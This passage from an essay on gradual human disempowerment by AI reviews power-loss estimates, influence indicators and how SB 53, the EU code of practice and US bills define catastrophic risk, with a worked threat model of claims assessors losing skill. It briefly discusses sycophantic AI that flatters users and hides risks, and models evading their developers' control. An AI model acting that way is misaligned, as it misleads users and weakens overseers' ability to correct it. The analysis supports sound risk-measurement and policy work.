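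According to the essay, such a world is more likely to end with a small elite holding most of the power than with nobody holding it. It gives a rough estimate that humans losing all influence despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch was far more pessimistic in 2024, when he estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that leads to extinction, a figure quoted by Kulveit and colleagues. Both figures are personal judgements, not results of a model. Whether a small elite or nobody holds power may matter little to most people, who would lose their influence either way.

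Jan Kulveit replied below the essay that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. This is already true, but it matters more to someone with no wage to fall back on. A pensioner who loses her pension may be unable to earn a living, unlike a worker who loses her savings. Kulveit also argued that culture shapes what consumers want, so spending power does not guarantee control over culture.

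His most important reply is that an AI can follow its instructions perfectly while most people lose influence, because the outcome depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving decisions they do not really make. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. The essay asks in response why officials would not notice and change the AI's goals. They might well do so at first, but changing those goals would become harder once they could no longer run the government without the AI.

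Kulveit compared such officials to the British king, who has no real say over the revenue that the tax authority still collects in his name. A reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, the French beheaded Louis XVI, and later British monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those kings. This weakens the comparison and suggests that there would probably be open conflict if an elite lost power.

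The essay also tries to give the strongest version of the argument it criticises, in which people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths. People who still want the truth then fall behind rivals who delegate more to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found a preference for a sycophantic assistant, which gives some support to the first step, although OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Employers who use AI for engineering or accounting also have strong reasons to want accurate answers, and the essay suggests that truthfulness in such checkable work might carry over to other subjects.

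People can lose influence over what an organisation does while still working in it. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If an assistant distorts its users' judgements but makes them more productive, their teams may still outcompete teams without AI. Important work would then reflect people's values less and less, even if every team included a person.

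The essay argues that researchers should give priority to sudden threats because gradual disempowerment leaves time to understand the problem and use powerful AI to help solve it. Waiting is reasonable for detailed remedies, which would be guesswork today, but not for measurement, because researchers in 2035 can't go back and record how much influence people had in 2026.

### Losing influence without losing welfare

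People often give up control for good reasons, as when they let a surgeon operate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake if that AI were wiser and less selfish than the people it replaced. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes controlling AI from controlling the things one cares about. For example, a city's residents might have no say in how an AI runs their water supply but still be able to demand clean water.

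In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales focuses on how disempowerment could happen and mostly sets aside whether it would be bad. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, he distinguishes three forms: *domination*, in which AI exercises power over people; *incapacitation*, in which it undermines their power to get what they want; and *disenfranchisement*, in which it plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. A prosperous population could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. AI has advanced quickly since he wrote, but it has done nothing close to running an economy and a state without people.

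Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could become richer as they lose influence. They call this *relative* disempowerment, and count it as a serious loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources. In the worse, *absolute* form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the short run would probably look really good for the average person, but that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep receiving a small share of the wealth forever.

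People without influence could not correct mistakes. This is a stronger reason to worry than poverty, since a small share of an enormous economy could support everyone in comfort. If residents can no longer replace the AI that runs their water supply, for example, they depend on it continuing to respond to them, so their present welfare is poor evidence of their future safety.

### Measuring influence

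Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each system. Some already exist, but most of the direct measures of influence do not.

| System | Proposed indicator | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Over a century of US data |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, and the share of major company decisions that AI makes | No standard measure |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI creates | Figures from individual platforms |
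| Culture | Number and depth of relationships with AI | Surveys and trials, with no common scale |
| State | Complexity of laws, and AI's role in courts, policy and security | No standard measure of human influence |
| State | How far voting and other democratic processes change outcomes | Existing political research, with no agreed measure for AI's effect |

The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to collect such indicators in one place, but researchers still disagree about what the indicators should measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the concept still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, and mentions forecasts and long-term studies only as methods that might detect it.

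How large AI's influence on culture appears depends on the indicator used. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the music service Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer labels such tracks and excludes them from its recommendations, so their low share of streams partly reflects a decision to limit AI's influence, as well as listeners' tastes.

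A useful test of gradual disempowerment has to examine whether people lose influence as they become less needed. If AI took over most of the work in some countries, and public opinion there still changed government decisions as much as before, that would be strong evidence against the central claim. Higher wages, faster growth or happier citizens would not be, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that all of these could come before the loss of influence. Heavy use of AI would not support the claim either, since people may delegate a great deal and still be able to take it back. Researchers could look for early evidence in places where a sudden rise or fall in oil revenue has changed how much the government needs its citizens, though a boom changes much else too.

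Another test would measure how hard it is to reverse course. Schools, companies and public agencies could periodically stop using AI for one function, or change its instructions after a vote, and record how long the change took and what it cost. A roughly constant cost over many years, while AI did more and more of the work, would be evidence against a growing lock-in. If the cost rose steadily, people would be losing the ability to reverse course, even if every other indicator looked good. The cost would have to include retraining people, because an agency might have the legal right to take a task back but nobody left who can do it. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment*, in which human inefficiency leads to more delegation, delegation makes human capacity atrophy, and resistance becomes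 less and less possible.

Both tests need a baseline. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes. If an agency already ignores the public in 2026, its indifference in 2036 would be little evidence of AI's influence. Researchers would have to compare the agency's conduct with its earlier record, and with that of similar agencies that adopted AI later or not at all.

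## Writing accumulation into threat models, safety frameworks and law

Measuring people's skill or influence for years is expensive, and a company has little reason to pay for it unless a law or its own safety policy counts slow harm as a risk. Most US rules for advanced AI don't count slow harm, because they define risk by the harm a single incident could cause.

### California's single-incident rule

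SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the definition. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model also has to do one of the following:

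- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model carries out 1,000 unrelated cyberattacks in a year, each causing $5 million of damage. The total is $5 billion, but no incident comes near the limit. The law doesn't define "incident", so the state might argue that a coordinated campaign was a single incident. That argument would be harder to make if the attacks had different operators and targets.

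Deleting the words "single incident" would bring those attacks within the definition, but not the claims worker's loss of skill. That loss is neither an injury nor damage to property, and an assistant that settles claims correctly does none of the listed things. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues mean by gradual disempowerment would also remain outside the definition.

The narrow wording has advantages. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the report must include the incident's date. If a profession gradually lost its skill, nobody could name the day it happened or know when the 15 days began. Causes are also easier to prove when investigators can examine what one model did on one occasion, whereas a decline over five years might come from several companies' assistants, worse training or harder claims.

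AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This seems right, but the same argument supports requiring companies to disclose what they know about slow harm, even if penalties would be premature. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Those definitions all concern which models and developers the law covers, so the law doesn't require anyone to reconsider its definition of catastrophic risk.

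### Europe's broader definition

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk could cover an effect that takes ten years to build up, because it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, summarises the definition as a significant impact that comes either from how widely a model is used or from its actual or foreseeable harm to people's health, safety, security or basic rights, or to society at large.

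The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply. Companies have a strong incentive to sign, because regulators will presume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. An appendix lists six features that contribute to a risk being systemic, and slow harm has about half of them:

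| Feature in the code | Does slow harm have it? |
|---|---|
| Increases with the model's capabilities | Sometimes |
| Increases with the model's reach | Yes |
| Can materialise rapidly | No |
| Can trigger other risks or chain reactions | Yes, if linked systems weaken one another |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Often |
| A few actors or events can do disproportionate harm | Rarely |

These features only contribute to the judgement, but the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This requirement could exclude the claims worker's case, since a fairly ordinary model may be good enough to take over her routine claims.

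Developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation comes closest to covering slow harm, because its description mentions influence over several turns of conversation. But the description also refers to the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, which probably leaves out dependence that nobody intended. Loss of control means people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so it doesn't cover people who slowly lose influence over their own government.

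Beyond the four mandatory risks, developers must consider a broad list that includes public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. They normally define acceptable risk by what the model can do, but for these other risks they may use another criterion if capability is unsuitable. A developer could therefore set a limit on the measured loss of skill among its users, but it would not have to choose a strict one. CSET notes that developers set their own level of acceptable risk and need to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances.

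The code's rules on monitoring suit slow harm better. They apply until a developer withdraws the model from the market, and the suggested methods include regular conversations with affected people, privacy-preserving analysis of logs and support for independent research on a model's effects. However, the code relaxes some duties for a model that is about as safe as an existing reference model, such as the duty to give outside evaluators free access. This makes sense for sudden risks, but if harm accumulates in users, a new model as safe as the last one adds the same amount of harm to a larger total.

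Incident reports under the code include start and end dates, or the best approximations, and any related patterns, such as aggregate data on near misses. A near miss is a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. An AI outage that an insurer's staff barely coped with might be one. If each outage of the same length came closer to failure than the last, the reports would show that staff were becoming less able to cope before a collapse. This decline would not show up in the reports if the assistant never went offline.

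### Company frameworks and bills in Congress

The leading developers' frameworks set thresholds mainly for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 most closely tracks only risks that meet five conditions, one of which is that the harm is instantaneous or irremediable. A slow harm therefore qualifies only if nobody can undo it, which may not be clear until late. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 added a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over their interactions. This covers a whole conversation or series of conversations, but the threshold is still for a capability. Neither framework sets a limit on the total harm that users have already suffered.

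In the US Congress, a bipartisan draft of June 2026 left the single-incident wording out of its definition of catastrophic risk, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The California, New York and Illinois laws all use that wording. In July, two of the draft's sponsors introduced its core as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which restored the wording, with the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion.

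The July bill sets a lower threshold for reporting than for intervention. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) observes that a developer would have to report a model's escape from control even if it did no harm, whereas the government could use its emergency powers only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The same division could work for slow harm, with evidence of gradual decline reported early and stronger evidence required for stronger measures.

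*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills and mentions no threshold for cumulative harm in any of them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the check would come before the model has had time to change anyone.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating a trajectory. It would let a federal testing centre limit how fast models' capabilities grow and require set levels of "meaningful human oversight". Slower growth would give people more time to adapt, but the claims worker could still lose 0.05 points of skill per claim to an assistant that never improved. The oversight rule may be more useful, because people cannot meaningfully oversee work they no longer know how to do. Slow harm would rarely qualify for the bill's emergency power before it was too late, because that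 power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to one sponsor quoted in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### Rules that already limit totals

Radiation protection shows that a rule can limit accumulated harm before an accident happens. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any single year. Someone who receives 50 in one year can therefore average no more than 12.5 a year over the other four. The five-year average prevents moderate doses from continuing indefinitely, which the yearly cap alone would allow.

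The rule works because the sievert puts different kinds of radiation on one scale, a badge can measure each worker's dose, and an employer controls the work. There is also a scientific reason to add up doses, since the commission assumes, for radiation protection, that cancer risk rises in proportion to the total dose. That assumption is contested at low doses, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its reliance on it.

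Even a five-year average only limits the rate of exposure. A worker who received 20 millisieverts every year for 45 years would accumulate 900 without breaking the rule. At the commission's estimate of about 4% per sievert, that dose would add nearly 4 percentage points to the lifetime risk of serious harm, mostly from cancer. A limit on lost skill would need a floor as well as a yearly allowance, because permitted losses could still add up until no skill remained, as they did for the claims worker under a discounted budget. It would also need a way to measure the loss, as a badge measures radiation dose. A test of unaided skill would come closer to this than a count of delegated tasks, which is more like counting hours spent near a reactor.

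Environmental law has tried to address the combined damage that many separate projects do to the same place. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 a White House council told agencies to include the combined effects of "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The council dropped this requirement in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew all its regulations under the Act in 2025. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. It also told courts to defer to agencies on such questions. After these changes, agencies could still study cumulative effects, but no government-wide regulation required them to.

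Assessment of this kind is possible because a project needs approval from a particular agency, which can consider what else is happening in the same valley. It is weaker than a radiation limit because the Act requires only a study, so an agency can find serious cumulative damage and still approve the project. Each new project may also look small beside the damage already done. AI deployments often need no approval that a study could be attached to. An insurer, for example, can give its staff an AI assistant without anyone's permission.

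### A threat model for a profession

The claims worker's case can be scaled up to a complete threat model. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a country has 10,000 claims assessors, divided equally among 40 insurers that all use the same AI assistant. Each assessor settles 20 claims a day with the assistant. Without it, an assessor with intact skills settles 12, and one who has lost more than 20 points of skill cannot settle difficult claims.

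The model should start from the outcome to prevent. Suppose 60,000 of the 200,000 daily claims are urgent, such as claims for uninhabitable homes. If the assistant goes offline, settling these at 12 claims per assessor per day takes 60,000 / 12 = 5,000 capable assessors, so the threshold is the loss of half the profession.

| Element | Value in this example |
|---|---|
| Damage state | Number of assessors who can no longer work alone |
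| Increments | 250 more assessors a month |
| Recovery | Supervised practice without the assistant |
| Threshold | 5,000 assessors |
| Trigger | A long outage of the shared assistant |
| Measurement | 400 randomly chosen assessors a month settle old claims unaided |
| Level that prompts action | 2,500 assessors |
| Who must act | Insurers first, then their regulator |

The level that prompts action has to be well below the threshold, because damage continues while people respond:

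action level = threshold − losses during the delay − measurement error

Suppose it takes two months to measure and confirm a problem, and six more to change how insurers work. During those eight months, the profession loses another 2,000 capable assessors. A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or 420 people. Subtracting both from 5,000 gives 2,580, so acting at 2,500 leaves 80 to spare.

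Retraining would not be enough by then. An assessor who has lost all her skill and regains 2% of the remaining loss each day needs 80 working days to get back to 20 points. If one in ten of the 7,500 assessors who are still capable can be spared to supervise a colleague, 750 people can be retrained every 80 days. That is just under 200 a month, fewer than the 250 a month still being lost.

Insurers would therefore have to limit delegation too. If an assessor loses 0.05 points per claim she delegates and recovers 2% of her accumulated loss each day, her loss levels off at 2.5 points for each claim she delegates daily, so she has to delegate fewer than eight a day to keep it below 20. A cap of five would hold a typical assessor's loss at 12.5 points, though someone who forgets twice as fast would still pass 20. Once losses stopped, three rounds of retraining would bring the profession back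 to nearly full strength in about a year. If insurers waited until only 2,500 capable assessors remained, it would take more than two and a half years to get back to 5,000. The profession recovers more slowly as its losses grow because fewer capable assessors are left to teach, whereas an individual assessor recovers faster the more she has lost.

A cheaper way to deal with the trigger would be to have half the assessors use a second assistant that did not fail at the same time as the first. An outage of either would then leave 5,000 people settling 20 claims a day each. Their total of 100,000 would be well above the 60,000 urgent claims, even if nobody could work without an assistant. This would protect only against outages. Assessors without the skill would still miss the assistants' mistakes, so a second threat model, with wrongly settled claims as the outcome, would need its own threshold.

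*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. Insurers probably know how many claims are urgent and how often the assistant fails, but they don't know how much skill assessors lose with each claim they delegate, or whether the loss levels off. The monthly tests should therefore begin before anyone caps delegation. If the number of assessors who cannot work alone stopped rising at 1,500, the model would give no reason to intervene.

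### When many firms each add a little

No single insurer has much reason to prevent this collapse. An insurer that has lost most of its skilled assessors may plan to borrow staff from competitors during an outage. This is a sensible plan for one insurer, but it fails if all 40 rely on it on the same day. Each insurer also employs only 2.5% of the profession, so it could argue that its contribution to the collapse is immaterial. SB 53 raises a similar problem for developers, since it covers only risks to which their model would "materially contribute".

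Water law offers a partial solution. Under the US Clean Water Act, regulators calculate how much of a pollutant a damaged lake or river can take each day, set aside a safety margin and divide the rest among the sources. If the same approach were applied to the insurers, a total limit of 2,500 assessors below the required skill would mean that no insurer could let more than a quarter of its staff fall below it. But factories and sewage works need permits while most farms don't, even though farm runoff often carries much of the phosphorus. A limit on insurers would similarly miss freelance assessors and firms that send claims abroad.

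Courts can also divide responsibility after harm has occurred. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women with cancer to sue makers of a drug their mothers had taken, even though the women could not show which company had made the pills. Each maker's liability depended on its share of the market. This worked because the pills were essentially identical and the injury was clear. AI assistants differ in how much practice they leave their users, so market share would be a poor measure of the harm each one caused.

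It seems better to give each party a duty it can carry out. The assistant's developer can measure how much each insurer delegates, but it cannot see how well the insurers' staff work without the assistant. Insurers can test their staff, but they shouldn't mark the tests, because they save money by delegating. The regulator can choose the sample, add up the results and impose a limit on all insurers at once, so that a careful insurer doesn't lose business to a careless one.

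### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose a cap on delegation costs insurers €20 million and a collapse would cost €500 million. If the cap would certainly prevent the collapse, it is worth imposing whenever the chance of a collapse is above 20 / 500, or 4%.

Acting on an alarm can be justified even if most alarms are false. Suppose 5 professions in 100 are heading for collapse, and the monthly test detects 90% of them but also raises an alarm for 10% of the others. On average, the test produces 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so an alarm is right about a third of the time, far above the 4% needed to justify the cap. If the cap cost €200 million, however, the chance would have to be above 40%, and acting on one alarm would be a mistake.

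A second sample could settle the matter with little extra work. If its errors are independent of the first sample's, 81% of professions that fail both tests are really in danger, which justifies even the expensive cap. It would take another month and 250 more assessors, which the action level already allows for. But a second sample doesn't help if the test is faulty, for example because the old claims are harder than the ones assessors now see.

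Emergency powers handle false alarms differently. Under the July FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an order to suspend a model would last 45 days provisionally and 90 days once final. The government would have to prove its case, make a fresh finding to renew the order, and lift it once the danger passed. These safeguards suit an order that shuts down a product, but retraining the claims assessors takes about a year, so the order could expire before they were ready. For slow harm, a milder, longer order would work better, such as a cap on delegation that expires after 18 months unless new tests show that the profession still needs it.
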